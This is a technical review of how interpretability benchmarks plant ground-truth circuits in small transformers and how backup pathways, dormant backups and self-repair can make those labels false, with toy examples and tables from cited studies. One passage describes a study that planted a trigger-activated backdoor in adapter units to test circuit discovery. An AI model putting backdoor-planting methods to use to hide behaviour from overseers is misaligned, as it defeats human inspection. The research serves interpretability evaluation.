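# Backup pathways and redundant computation as threats to planted ground truth labels

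## What is a planted ground truth label, and what would make it false?

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain how a neural network computes its answers by tracing the computation through the network's parts. Much of it concerns transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models. A typical finding is that a few specific parts carry out a particular task. Such findings are hard to check because nobody knows beforehand how an ordinary trained model does anything. Some researchers therefore build small transformers whose working parts they have chosen in advance. They publish each model with a list of those parts, called the ground truth label, and grade interpretability methods by how well they recover the list. These grades are valid only if the list is right. But a trained network has many spare parts, and if some of them also learn the task, a method can lose marks for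 correctly identifying them.

### Components, circuits and ablation

A transformer turns a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) into a score, called a logit, for each possible output. At each token position it keeps a running vector of numbers, the residual stream, which is the sum of the token's initial embedding and everything that earlier layers have written. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Attention heads and MLP layers (multilayer perceptrons) read from the stream and add their results back to it. Attention heads move information from one position to another, and the heads in a layer work in parallel, each adding its output independently. MLP layers then process each position separately. Whatever a component writes stays in the stream until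 a later one deletes it, so any later component can in principle use it.

A model's components can be treated as nodes in a graph, with an edge wherever one component's output can reach a later one. A circuit is a subset of these nodes and edges that carries out some task. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced a well-known circuit of 26 attention heads in the language model GPT-2 small. These heads supply the name "Mary" at the end of a sentence in which John gives a drink to Mary.

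To find out what a component does, researchers ablate it by overwriting its output and checking how the model's answer changes. The replacement value matters a good deal, but *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) lists it among the choices that researchers often leave implicit. In a toy model meant to compute 3x + 2, an attention head P writes 3x and an MLP layer Q writes 2 on every input. The model outputs their sum, so x = 4 gives 14.

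- Zero ablation sets P to 0, and the output falls to 2.
- Mean ablation sets P to its average over a dataset. If x runs from 1 to 5, that average is 9 and the output is 11.
- Resample ablation gives P the value it has on a different input. With x = 1 as that input, P writes 3 and the output is 5.

Zero-ablating Q instead lowers the output to 12, while mean and resample ablation leave it at 14, because Q writes 2 on every input. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that mean and resample ablation delete the information that varies across a dataset and keep what is constant. Zero ablation deletes both, and it can also push a model's activations far from their normal values.

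Researchers can ablate a node or a single edge. Overwriting a node changes what every later component receives from it, while overwriting an edge changes what only one of them receives. Ablating a node is therefore the same as ablating all its outgoing edges at once, as *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) explains.

An interchange intervention is the same operation as resample ablation, but with a prediction about the output. The researcher runs the model on a base input, gives a chosen component its value from a source input, and compares the output with what the supposed circuit implies. If P carries 3x, then running x = 4 with P's value from x = 1 should give 3·1 + 2 = 5. Swapping a component that has no part in the task should leave the answer at 14. The training methods that plant circuits use losses that penalize departures from such predictions.

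Two measures of an ablation's effect can disagree, and much of the trouble with backups comes from that. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, define them as follows, for an output y, a component P with new value p′, and all other components M with their original values m:

- total effect = y(P = p′) − y, where every later component recomputes its output;
- direct effect = y(P = p′, M = m) − y, where every other component keeps the value it had in the undisturbed run.

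In the toy model, zeroing P at x = 4 has a direct effect and a total effect of −12. If we add a later head R that writes 3x when P writes zero and nothing otherwise, the direct effect is still −12, but the total effect is 0 because R replaces the missing 12. McGrath and colleagues use a similar toy to show how self-repair, in which later components compensate for an ablated one, can make an important component appear to do nothing.

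### Why researchers plant circuits

We can trust a procedure for checking circuits only if we have seen it distinguish true circuits from false ones. *INTERPBENCH* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) points out that nobody knows the true circuits of the models that matter. Earlier evaluations graded discovery methods against circuits that people had found by hand, such as the one in GPT-2 small. That circuit is an unreliable standard because it leaves out the first MLP layer. When Gupta and colleagues replaced GPT-2 small's components one at a time, replacing that layer changed the output 99.9% of the time. The circuit omits it because Wang and colleagues had studied only attention heads. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) calls both hand-found and planted circuits "reference circuits", which is a weaker claim than "ground truth".

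The position has not changed much since. In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) say they know of no established way to obtain a unique or provably correct circuit for a real-world transformer. They regard models whose circuits are known by construction as the clearest source of labels.

The most literal way to construct such a model is to write its weights. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) does this with a compiler for programs in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond roughly to what transformer components can do. The compiler first traces the program into a graph of operations and works out which values each variable can take. It then translates each operation separately, turning those that act on one position into MLP blocks and those that gather information across positions into attention heads. Finally, it assigns the blocks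 to layers, gives every variable its own subspace of the residual stream, and fills in the weight matrices.

One of their examples computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter "x". The compiled model needs one MLP layer to mark each "x" and one attention head to average the marks. Its residual stream has 14 dimensions: 12 hold the input, one holds the marks and one holds the running fraction. Because the architecture alternates attention and MLP layers and starts with attention, the model also contains an attention layer and an MLP layer that do nothing.

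The label on a Tracr model can hardly be wrong, because the compiler wrote the circuit and the idle components contain only zeros, so they cannot carry a second route. But the zeros also make these models poor test subjects. Gupta and colleagues object that most of a Tracr model's weights and activations are zero, unlike those of any normally trained model, and that nobody can sensibly tune a discovery method on networks so different from its real targets. Lindner and colleagues had tried to make the models more realistic by compressing the residual stream into fewer dimensions, but this does not fill the idle components.

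Gupta and colleagues trained new transformers to implement the compiled circuits, with up to four attention heads per layer so that some heads would fall outside the circuit. Their collection, InterpBench, contains 86 models. For the "x"-counting task, they compared each model's weights with those of an ordinarily trained transformer using KL divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. The divergence was 6.87 for the Tracr model and 0.16 for the InterpBench model. But the spare heads now have non-zero weights, and training can make them contribute to the task, so the label has to be checked.

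### What the label claims

A label is a list of components, and people attach different claims to it, such as sufficiency, necessity and exclusivity. Sufficiency means that the model still does the task when everything outside the list is ablated. Researchers call the degree to which it does so faithfulness. Necessity means that the model can't do the task when the listed components are ablated. Exclusivity means that nothing outside the list contributes information to the answer while the model runs undisturbed.

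Benchmarks depend on exclusivity more than their definitions suggest. Tan and colleagues define a circuit as a sparse subgraph sufficient to reproduce a behaviour, so a label can meet their definition even if the model also contains a duplicate circuit. However, their scoring counts every unlisted edge as a wrong answer, which is fair only if the unlisted edges do nothing for the task. Gupta and colleagues make exclusivity an explicit requirement, accepting a circuit as correctly planted only if the components outside it do not affect the output.

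None of these claims follows from the others. Suppose a model must choose between two names, and the wrong name has a logit of 2. The planted head adds 4 to the right name's logit, and an unlabelled head adds 1. The model gets the answer right with the planted head alone, 4 to 2, and wrong without it, 1 to 2. The planted head is therefore sufficient and necessary, but the exclusivity claim is false because the unlabelled head supplies a fifth of the right name's logit.

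In the toy model with the extra head R, a label listing P and Q fails only the necessity condition. P and Q suffice for the answer 14, and R writes nothing while P works, but the answer is still 14 when P is zeroed. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, compare such redundant parts to an OR gate. Disrupting either input alone leaves a working run intact, and restoring either one repairs a disrupted run. In an AND gate, by contrast, each input is necessary and neither is sufficient. Necessity can also fail for a simpler reason. In InterpBench's identity task, where the model only has to copy its input, at least one labelled component had a measured effect of 0.00 when Gupta and colleagues swapped it.

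If the label for the original toy model lists P but omits Q, it is not sufficient, because zeroing everything outside the list gives the wrong output, 12. P is still necessary, and Q's output contains no information about x.

Planted models do show such splits. In *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026), the researchers planted a backdoor in chosen units of an adapter. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off, and an adapter is a small set of weights added to an existing model. Ablating the planted units removed the behaviour on every held-out prompt, but keeping only those units reproduced it in just two of eleven models. All eleven had a working circuit made entirely of planted units, but the full planted set also contained units that suppressed the behaviour once the rest of the adapter was gone. The label therefore included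 too many units, and a test of necessity alone would not have detected this.

### Four ways for a label to be false

An active duplicate is an unlabelled route that contributes to the answer while the planted circuit is working. The unlabelled head with its 1 logit is a weak example. Wang and colleagues describe the extreme case, a model that runs two identical and separate circuits, C₁ and C₂, either of which is enough. A label that lists only C₁ passes any test of sufficiency, so they propose a further criterion called completeness. If F(C) is the average performance of a circuit C with everything outside it ablated, and M is the whole model, then |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small for every subset K of the circuit. In other words, the circuit and the model should perform about equally well after the same parts are removed from both. If C = C₁ and all of it is removed, the circuit is empty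 and fails while the model still succeeds using C₂, and the large gap shows that the label is missing something.

A dormant backup affects the answer only after something removes or disturbs the planted circuit. R is one, and Wang and colleagues found natural examples in GPT-2 small, where some heads take over copying the name when the usual heads are ablated. If a model has a dormant backup, the label is still true as a description of what the model does in a normal run, but false as a claim that the model cannot do the task without the listed components. This distinction is awkward in practice because ablating components to check the label may itself switch the backup on.

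A label can list all the right components and still be wrong about how they connect. Suppose that, according to the label, component A reaches C only through B, but A also feeds C directly. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that patching whole components cannot distinguish these two arrangements, and that only patching individual paths can. InterpBench has a similar problem inside its attention heads. A head has separate inputs for deciding where to look (queries and keys) and what to copy (values). The benchmark's labels list edges, but training constrained only whole heads, so a model may solve its task through either kind of input or both. Gupta and colleagues therefore merge each head's inputs before they score a method. This is a reasonable fix, but the merged labels cannot support any claim about which input carried the information.

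The remaining fault is an outside component whose constant output the circuit needs, like Q when the label omits it. Wang and colleagues noticed that later components may rely on an earlier one's average output as an implicit bias term, and Gupta and colleagues concede that their training allows this. One InterpBench model compares the fractions of opening and closing tokens in a sequence. Swapping any outside component, or setting it to its mean, changed practically none of that model's answers. Zeroing the median outside component changed 75% of the answers, and zeroing the worst one changed all of them. Some of these changes may just reflect general damage to the network, since zeros can push it far from its usual values.

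A constant like this carries no information about the input, so it is not a second route. After P is ablated in the original toy model, Q still writes 2 whether the right answer is 5 or 17, so it cannot replace the planted circuit. The label omits a fixed offset, which mean or resample ablation would have left in place. However, Gupta and colleagues note that their training holds components outside the circuit constant only on inputs like those of the task. On unfamiliar inputs, the same component may start to vary, and its output could then carry information.

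## How does training plant a circuit, and which backup routes can it miss?

Researchers who plant a circuit by training start with a description of the circuit and a transformer with random weights. Training on right answers alone is not enough, because a model can answer correctly without computing the answer in the intended way. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, found this when they trained the language model BERT to judge how two sentences are logically related. With extra training examples, the model gave excellent answers, but its internals mostly failed to match the intended computation. Their solution, interchange intervention training (IIT), performs interchange interventions during training and penalizes the model whenever its output differs from what the intended circuit implies. InterpBench uses a stricter version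 called SIIT. How well either method excludes a second route depends on which components it swaps, how many at a time, and what values it puts in them.

### Turning a circuit into a loss

IIT needs two models of the same task. The high-level model H is a small program whose intermediate results are named variables, and the low-level model M is the network to be trained. A map Π assigns each variable V in H to a set of components in M, written Π(V). The label will list these components.

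In most of InterpBench, H is a Tracr model. Gupta and colleagues map each of its layers to the same layer of the new transformer, with each attention head mapped to a randomly chosen head in that layer and the MLP mapped to the MLP. Components with no variable mapped to them are outside the circuit.

A variable can also map to several components. In InterpBench's version of the name-copying task from GPT-2 small, each node of a simplified circuit maps to an entire layer of a transformer with four heads per layer. An intervention swaps all of a node's components at once, so two heads in that layer could do the same job without making the label false, and only components outside the map put the label at risk.

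Let IntInv(M, b, s, C) be the output of M on the base input b when the components C take the values they have on the source input s. The interchange loss is then

L_IIT = Σ Loss( IntInv(H, b, s, V), IntInv(M, b, s, Π(V)) ), summed over pairs of inputs b and s.

In InterpBench, each training step picks a variable V at random, makes the same swap in H and M, and compares their outputs. H's output is the target, and only M's weights change. Loss is cross-entropy (the negative logarithm of the probability that M gives to the required answer) when the answer is a category, and squared error when it is a number.

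Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network that computes AND, which is true only if both inputs, p and q, are true. H has one variable for each input, and each variable maps to one hidden unit. With true as 1 and false as 0, the first unit computes 0.45p + 0.05q and the second computes 0.05p + 0.5q. The network outputs "true" when the sum of the two units is more than 1, which is correct for all four possible inputs.

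H and the network disagree when the base is p = 0, q = 1, the source is p = 1, q = 0, and the first unit is swapped. H combines a true p from the source with a true q from the base, so it outputs "true". The network adds 0.45 in the first unit, from the source, to 0.5 in the second, from the base, and outputs "false" because the sum is only 0.95. Six of the 32 possible swaps (16 ordered pairs of inputs for each of the two variables) go wrong like this.

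Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of these swaps on which the two models agree, here 26 of 32, or 81.25%. Larger networks usually have too many pairs to check them all, so Geiger and colleagues usually estimate IIA from a random sample.

One training step on the failed swap raises the IIA to 100%, although the loss is still not zero. Each unit still carries some of the other unit's input, with a weight of 0.05. That is too weak to push any of the 32 sums to the wrong side of the threshold, so it does not lower the IIA. A model can therefore have a perfect IIA while information leaks between its parts, as long as the leak never changes an answer.

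### Why IIT leaves the other components free

The interchange loss swaps only components in the map. As a result, IIT can produce a network with perfect accuracy in which the mapped node passes every swap but unmapped nodes still affect the output. Gupta and colleagues show this with a three-node network that should compute 3x + 2 and has only one node in the circuit.

For example, suppose the mapped node P writes 3x, the unmapped nodes U and W write x and 2 − x, and the output is the sum of all three.

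- With x = 4, the output is 12 + 4 − 2 = 14, as it should be.
- If P takes its value from x = 1, the output is 3 + 4 − 2 = 5, which is also right. U and W always add up to 2, so this swap works for every pair of inputs and the interchange loss is zero.
- If U takes its value from x = 1, the output is 12 + 1 − 2 = 11. It should have stayed at 14, but IIT never tries this swap.

U and W are not backups for P, since together they supply only the constant 2. In a sum like this one, zero interchange loss rules out a partial duplicate. Suppose P wrote only 2x and the unmapped nodes together wrote x + 2. Swapping P's value from x = 1 into a run on x = 4 would then give 2 + 6 = 8 instead of 5. But when the answer is a category, the planted component only has to outweigh the others, so a duplicate can remain without changing the answer.

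Geiger and colleagues prove that if the interchange loss is zero, H is a causal abstraction of M, meaning that swapping a variable in H and its mapped components in M has the same effect on the output. This doesn't exclude U and W, for a reason that Gupta and colleagues explain on their project page. Geiger and colleagues equate their result with a stronger relation, defined by Beckers and Halpern, which also covers interventions on parts of the network outside the map, but the interchange loss never tests those interventions. The project page describes a network with two hidden units whose interchange loss is zero, even though changing the unmapped unit flips the output. The proof is valid for the swaps it covers, but a benchmark label is also a claim about the rest of the network.

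### The strictness loss and the stopping rule

SIIT, or strict interchange intervention training, adds a penalty for the missing swaps. At each step it picks a component U outside the map, gives it a value from another input, and requires the right answer for the base input, y_b:

L_strict = Σ Loss( y_b, IntInv(M, b, s, U) ), summed over pairs of inputs b and s.

In the example above, swapping U moved the output from 14 to 11, which adds a squared error of 9. Training can remove that error by making U constant. The third loss, the behaviour loss, is the ordinary one and requires the right answer when nothing is swapped:

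L_behaviour = Σ Loss( y_b, M(b) ), summed over inputs b.

Gupta and colleagues also considered other fixes, such as freezing the weights outside the circuit or blocking gradients there. (A gradient gives the direction in which to adjust each weight.) None worked as well as the strictness loss, which they regard as the simplest option. They suspect the other fixes fell short because the residual streams were very small and the components outside the circuit, which started with random weights, kept adding noise to the dimensions that carried the signal. The strictness loss made some of those components' outputs much smaller.

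For the 16 main models, Gupta and colleagues updated the parameters three times per batch of 512 examples, once for each loss. They gave the interchange and behaviour losses a weight of 1 and the strictness loss a weight between 0.4 and 10, depending on the task. In a trial on four tasks with at most ten passes through the data, a strictness weight of 0.5 did best on average. Lower values left components outside the circuit with more influence, while higher values made the planted circuit less accurate under swaps. The two aims therefore compete, at least early in training, and the designer has to balance them for each task.

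Training stopped when a model reached 100% IIA and 100% strict interchange intervention accuracy (SIIA) on a validation set. SIIA is the share of swaps of unmapped components that leave the model's output unchanged. These are demanding targets, but they have limits:

- They count answers, so they do not record how close an answer came to changing.
- They use inputs drawn from the same distribution as the training data.
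- For the 16 main models, the strictness test swaps one outside component at a time.

Testing only on familiar inputs can miss large failures. Geiger and colleagues trained an image network to read a grid of four handwritten digits, in which the top-left digit indicates which of the others to report. A version trained with the basic interchange loss had an IIA of 99.47% on the training data, but only 16.88% on a test set with digits in positions where they had never appeared during training. Adding swaps between different grid positions raised the test figure to 94.85%. InterpBench's validation sets are random samples of the task's inputs, so they would not reveal this kind of failure.

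The stopping rule was also looser for the 69 models added to InterpBench later, and many of them finished slightly below 100%. For instance, the model that counts how often each token occurs has an IIA of 99.919% and an SIIA of 99.623%. A shortfall this small could come from a few odd inputs or from a weak unlabelled route, and we can't tell which from the percentages alone.

### Outside components that cover for each other

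Evan Anders, who extended InterpBench in 2024 with Adrià Garriga-Alonso, one of its creators, saw a possible flaw in swapping components outside the circuit one at a time. Suppose a model has three attention heads and an MLP, and the planted circuit consists of one head and the MLP. When the strictness loss swaps one of the two outside heads, the other stays intact. Both could therefore learn to compute the same thing as the planted head, and the MLP could compare the three heads and ignore whichever one disagreed. The model would still answer correctly after each swap, so the strictness loss would not penalize the two unlabelled heads for carrying the information. Anders presented this as speculation, not as something he had found in a model.

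Training could plausibly move in this direction because, as Anders points out, the behaviour loss and the strictness loss conflict even though both train the model towards the same answer. The behaviour loss rewards any component that helps the model answer, wherever it is, while the strictness loss is meant to make components outside the circuit irrelevant. Anders lowered the behaviour weight to 0.4 to match his strictness weight.

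His main remedy was to swap a random subset S of the outside components, including each one independently with probability 50%:

L_strict = Σ Loss( y_b, IntInv(M, b, s, S) ), summed over pairs of inputs b and s.

With two outside heads, a quarter of the steps swap neither, a quarter swap both, and half swap just one. The heads can no longer rely on each other, because neither has the right information when both are swapped.

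Swapping all the outside components every time would miss some faults. In the 3x + 2 example, swapping U and W together from x = 1 into a run on x = 4 gives 12 + 1 + 1 = 14, the same output as before, because the two nodes still cancel. Swapping U alone gives 11, which reveals the problem. Random subsets include both kinds of swap.

In practice, training does not cover every subset of the components outside the circuit equally well. Ten such components have 1,023 non-empty subsets, and each additional component roughly doubles that number. Gupta and colleagues cite this exponential growth as one reason their approach is hard to scale. The chance of catching a particular backup depends on how many components must be swapped together to expose it.

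InterpBench adopted the change for its 69 later models. Gupta and colleagues say that it discourages "backup behavior", in which components outside the circuit that training has not swapped become active and help lower the loss. They give this as their reason for the change, not as a measured effect. They also followed Anders in summing the three losses and updating the weights once per batch. Anders had worried that separate updates were pulling the model towards three different solutions in turn.

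Gupta and colleagues compared circuit discovery methods on the 16 main models, which they had trained with the older procedure of swapping one outside component at a time. Anders's objection therefore applies to the models used for the published rankings.

### Four models that the losses treat differently

A small invented example shows which backups each test can catch. A planted component P and two unlabelled components, B1 and B2, all carry the same input x, which is either +1 or −1. A final step, the readout, combines them into a logit, and the sign of that logit is the model's answer. The base input is +1 and the source input is −1. "Patched" means a component takes its value from the source, so it carries −1 instead of +1.

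| Readout | Intact | P patched | B1 patched | B1 and B2 patched | P zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required sign | + | − | + | + | not tested in training |
| 3P | 3 | −3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 3P + B1 + B2 | 5 | −1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| P + B1 + B2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| 3P, or B1 + B2 if P is zero | 3 | −3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

The intact column corresponds to the behaviour loss, and "P patched" to the interchange loss. "B1 patched" is the original strictness test, and Anders added the test that patches B1 and B2 together. None of the losses involves zeroing P.

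With the readout 3P, the label is simply true. The model ignores B1 and B2, and it has no answer when P is gone.

In the readout 3P + B1 + B2, B1 and B2 act as an active duplicate of P. They supply two fifths of the intact logit, and the answer is still right after P is zeroed. But P outweighs B1 and B2 combined, so it determines the answer whenever the components disagree. Every trained column therefore has the required sign, and the model scores 100% on IIA and SIIA, even when the strictness test patches both B1 and B2.

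The duplicate does affect cross-entropy, which depends on how strongly the logit favours the required answer. If the logit favours it by z, the loss is ln(1 + e^(−z)). Patching P gives a loss of about 0.31 with the duplicate, compared with 0.05 for the readout 3P. Patching B1 and B2 together gives the same two losses. But patching B1 alone leaves a logit of 3 in both models, so the original strictness loss is the same for each. Anders's change therefore lets the strictness loss penalize the duplicate in this case, although the interchange loss already did.

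The pressure to remove a duplicate depends on the planted component's weight. If the readout is 10P + B1 + B2, patching P gives −8 and a loss of only about 0.0003, so there is almost no pressure to remove B1 and B2. Yet they still give the right answer when P is zeroed. Because all the signs are already correct, the stopping rule can also end training before the duplicate has shrunk. Gupta and colleagues found very small gradients in their finished models, possibly because they had trained them to 100% on both measures. Small gradients mean that further training would remove a duplicate slowly, but they don't show that one is present.

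The readout P + B1 + B2 is a majority vote, a simple version of what Anders feared. It passes the original strictness test because patching B1 or B2 alone leaves the other two components in the majority. The label is badly wrong, since B1 and B2 together can override P. Patching both reveals the error by turning the answer negative. The interchange loss also catches it, because patching P should make the answer negative but leaves it at +1.

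These two tests agree because they produce the same state. Patching P from −1 into a run on +1 leaves P at −1 and both outside components at +1. Patching B1 and B2 from +1 into a run on −1 gives the same three values, and in both cases the required answer is negative. So when there is only one labelled component, patching all the outside components together repeats the interchange test with the inputs exchanged. The interchange loss would also penalize a simple vote in Anders's three-head model. Joint patching adds more when a circuit has several labelled components, because it can give all of them values from one input and all the outside components values from another. The interchange loss swaps one variable at a time and may never produce that combination.

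The last readout uses 3P in normal operation and switches to a dormant backup, B1 + B2, only when P is zero. P is +1 or −1 on every input, so no interchange intervention can set it to zero. On every swap, this model gives the same output as the model that uses only 3P, so all three losses are identical for the two models. Changing the loss weights, training for longer or swapping more outside components would make no difference. SIIA also misses the backup because it relies on the same swaps.

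A real network is unlikely to contain a switch that responds only to exact zero, but one that responds whenever P's output is unusually small would escape in the same way. The losses would not reward the model for developing such a switch either, so it would have to arise for some other reason. Mean ablation might expose it, depending on the mix of inputs. If +1 and −1 are equally common, P's average output is zero and the backup takes over, but if three quarters of the inputs are +1, the average is 0.5 and the backup in the table stays inactive.

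## How much do language models compensate when a component is removed?

The training losses that plant a circuit don't reward a model for developing a dormant backup, but ordinary language models seem to develop something like one anyway. Wang and colleagues discovered this in 2022, when they disabled three important attention heads in GPT-2 small and the model performed almost as well as before. Studies from 2023 and 2024 found similar compensation in other models and on ordinary text, though the amount varied greatly between components and between inputs. Measurements from 2025 and 2026 mostly confirm that compensation is common, but some larger models restore much less of what they lose. None of these models contains a planted circuit, so we can't use the results to estimate how often a planted label is wrong, but they do show what someone checking a label by ablation can miss.

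### The backup heads in GPT-2 small

In the indirect object identification (IOI) task, the model has to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The right answer is Mary, the name that appears only once. Wang and colleagues generated these sentences from 15 templates, with random names, places and objects. They scored the model by its logit difference, the logit of the right name minus the logit of the repeated one. Across 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small had an average logit difference of 3.56 and gave the right name the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

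Wang and colleagues used path patching to find the heads that supply the name. They ran the model on an IOI sentence, replaced one head's output with its output from a matching sentence with three unrelated names, and kept every other attention head at its original value. The change could then reach the output only directly or through MLP layers. Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 mattered most for the right answer (the layer comes first, then the head, both counted from zero). They called these heads name movers because they attend mainly to the right name and copy it to the output. Two more heads, 10.7 and 11.10, make the right name less likely and are called negative name movers.

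Most kinds of head in the circuit had several copies. To check that they had not missed any name movers, Wang and colleagues mean-ablated the three they had found all at once, and the logit difference fell by only 5%. They repeated the path patching on the ablated model and found other heads now had large direct effects on the output. They selected eight of these, each with an effect above 2% and no other role in the circuit, and called them backup name movers. They describe the choice of eight as arbitrary.

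These heads are less uniform than their name suggests. Before the ablation, four of them behaved much like name movers, two attended equally to both names, and two attended mainly to the wrong one. The negative name movers also changed after the ablation. They pushed less strongly against the right name, and head 10.7 even began to favour it. The 5% figure is the net result of all these changes, so it doesn't mean that the backups restored 95% of what the name movers had contributed.

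Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured the backups' share more directly in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. On their prompts, removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference by about 11%, from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When the researchers removed the name movers but kept the backups at their original outputs, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57, so the backups' response helps preserve the answer. This further drop is only about half of the 1.11 rise in the backups' direct contribution, presumably because other components adjusted in turn.

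Before the ablation, the backups were already adding 0.57 to the logit difference, so as a group they were partly an active duplicate of the name movers. A label that listed only the three name movers would have been false even for the intact model.

The backups' response also depended on which heads were removed. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 whose removal came closest to disturbing the model as much as removing the name movers did. Removing those sets did not affect the eight backups in particular, so their response was not just a general reaction to damage.

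### Factual recall and the Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues looked for compensation in a different task and a much larger model, a 7-billion-parameter language model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 prompts from Counterfact, a dataset of factual statements. For example, the model should answer "baseball" when prompted for the sport Honus Wagner plays professionally. They resample-ablated one whole attention or MLP layer at a time, at the last token. They averaged the results over 15 replacement prompts because the results from individual replacements were noisy.

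They measured each layer's direct effect on the logit of the model's preferred answer, both in a normal run and after the ablation. The compensation is the total change in the layers that come afterwards:

compensation = Σ (direct effect after the ablation − direct effect before it), summed over all later attention and MLP layers.

Without compensation, ablating a layer should do at least as much harm as losing its direct effect, since later layers may also depend on its output. For most layers and prompts, the harm was smaller. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more to the answer. McGrath and colleagues named this compensation the Hydra effect. After the ablation, some late MLP layers also lowered the logit of the preferred answer less than they normally do.

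At the middle layers, where these effects were strongest, the two effects together restored about 70% of the lost logit. If a layer contributed 1 logit directly, ablating it would lower the output by only about 0.3, so an ordinary ablation test would make the layer look less than a third as important as it was. The paper also reports a figure of 92% for layer 23 of 32, but this is a measure of how closely the compensation tracked the direct effect from prompt to prompt, not how much of the loss the model restored.

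Compensation was harder to see at either end of the network. Early layers had almost no direct effect on the answer, although ablating them did a lot of damage. The last layers had a direct effect, but few layers came after them to compensate.

Wang and colleagues suspected that GPT-2 small learned its backups because of dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. McGrath and colleagues found compensation in a model trained without dropout, and they say this disproves the explanation. But it shows only that compensation can arise without dropout, which may still have contributed in GPT-2 small. Anyone planting a circuit therefore can't rely on training without dropout to prevent backups.

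### Single heads on ordinary text

The two earlier studies used narrow sets of prompts, and McGrath and colleagues removed entire layers. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested single attention heads on ordinary text. They define self-repair as

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE.

Self-repair is the total effect of an ablation minus its direct effect, or Δlogit − ΔDE. Δlogit is the change in the logit of the correct next token after the ablation, and ΔDE is the change in the ablated head's own direct effect.

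In Rushing and Nanda's example, a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit. Ablating the head removes this contribution, so ΔDE = −0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, so the rest of the model has made up 60% of the loss. If the logit fell by 0.7, self-repair would be −0.2. The ablation would also have disrupted later components, which Rushing and Nanda regard as breakage and exclude from their study.

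They applied this to the open model Pythia-1B on 1 million tokens of its training data. They resample-ablated each head in turn and averaged the results over all the tokens. For many heads, the logit fell by less than the head's direct effect. This was true even for heads in the last layer, where only the final normalization step can compensate.

Averaging self-repair over all tokens can be misleading, because most heads make a large direct contribution on only a few. When Rushing and Nanda compared models of different sizes and families, they tested each head only on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair on these tokens, but repair may look different on the rest.

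The repair was usually incomplete, and it varied widely between heads and between tokens for the same head. Rushing and Nanda plotted results for four heads in Pythia-410M on each of 5,000 tokens. Two of the heads, 22.11 and 20.6, showed repair on average, but on some tokens the amount was far above or below what the head had contributed. When the repair exceeded the head's contribution, the model did better without the head. Rushing and Nanda conclude that no simple rule, such as 70% repair for every late head, fits the data. They also warn against expressing repair as a percentage of the direct effect on each token, because a direct effect close to zero produces enormous percentages.

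This variation is a problem for testing labels because a backup might replace a planted component completely on some inputs and do nothing on others. The average result would suggest that the model partly needs the component, even though on some inputs the model can do without it.

### Larger models can compensate less

Most recent work tests how far these findings extend. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest limit, from a study of the IOI task in six Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. All six were trained on the same data in the same order, which makes the effect of size easier to isolate.

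The researchers zero-ablated the heads that retrieve the right name. Removing the same number of heads would have done different amounts of damage in different models, so they adjusted each ablation to remove roughly 0.8 logits of direct contribution. They then tested the models on 2,000 new prompts. The share restored is (D − H)/D, where D is the direct contribution lost and H is the fall in the logit difference. The last column gives the fall in the logit difference when the researchers kept selected backup heads at their original outputs so they could not respond.

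| Model size | Direct contribution lost (D) | Fall in output (H) | Share restored | Fall without the backup response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.797 | −0.067 | 108% | 0.078 |
| 1B | 0.795 | −0.226 | 128% | −0.125 |
| 1.4B | 0.756 | −0.027 | 104% | 0.354 |
| 2.8B | 0.888 | 0.476 | 46% | 1.316 |
| 6.9B | 0.829 | 0.561 | 32% | 0.675 |
| 12B | 0.851 | 0.581 | 32% | 0.878 |

A negative fall means that the model favoured the right name more strongly after the ablation than before. The three smaller models restored slightly more than they had lost, while the three larger ones restored less than half. Most of the change occurs between 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters. The table contains only one trained model of each size, so we cannot tell from it how much of the pattern is due to chance differences between training runs. The paper also reports a similar trend in OPT, another model family.

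The larger models still have backups. At every size, the output fell further when the selected heads could not respond, by about 0.3 logits in the 12-billion-parameter model. It took 34 backup heads to account for 90% of the positive response in that model, the largest, compared with one in the 1-billion-parameter model. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues suggest that responses spread over many heads may partly cancel out, but they haven't tested this.

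Compensation also depends on the type of damage. In a separate experiment, rounding the weights of the retrieval heads to 4-bit precision weakened the heads without switching them off. The 410-million-parameter model then restored only about 45% of the lost contribution, and the largest model about 9%. A model that fully compensates for one intervention may therefore compensate much less for another, even on the same task.

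Planted models are usually much smaller than any of these, but inferring from their size that they would compensate fully would be a large extrapolation. The Pythia models learned from a broad mixture of text, whereas a planted model typically learns one task under losses meant to stop other components from contributing to it.

Limited evidence suggests that training on a single task can increase compensation. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) fine-tuned a model on IOI and tracked self-repair for name mover head 9.9 using Rushing and Nanda's measure. Self-repair rose steadily during training until an abrupt shift. The paper describes this as an initial investigation, and it follows only one head in a model already trained on general text.

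### Activity after an ablation is not always compensation

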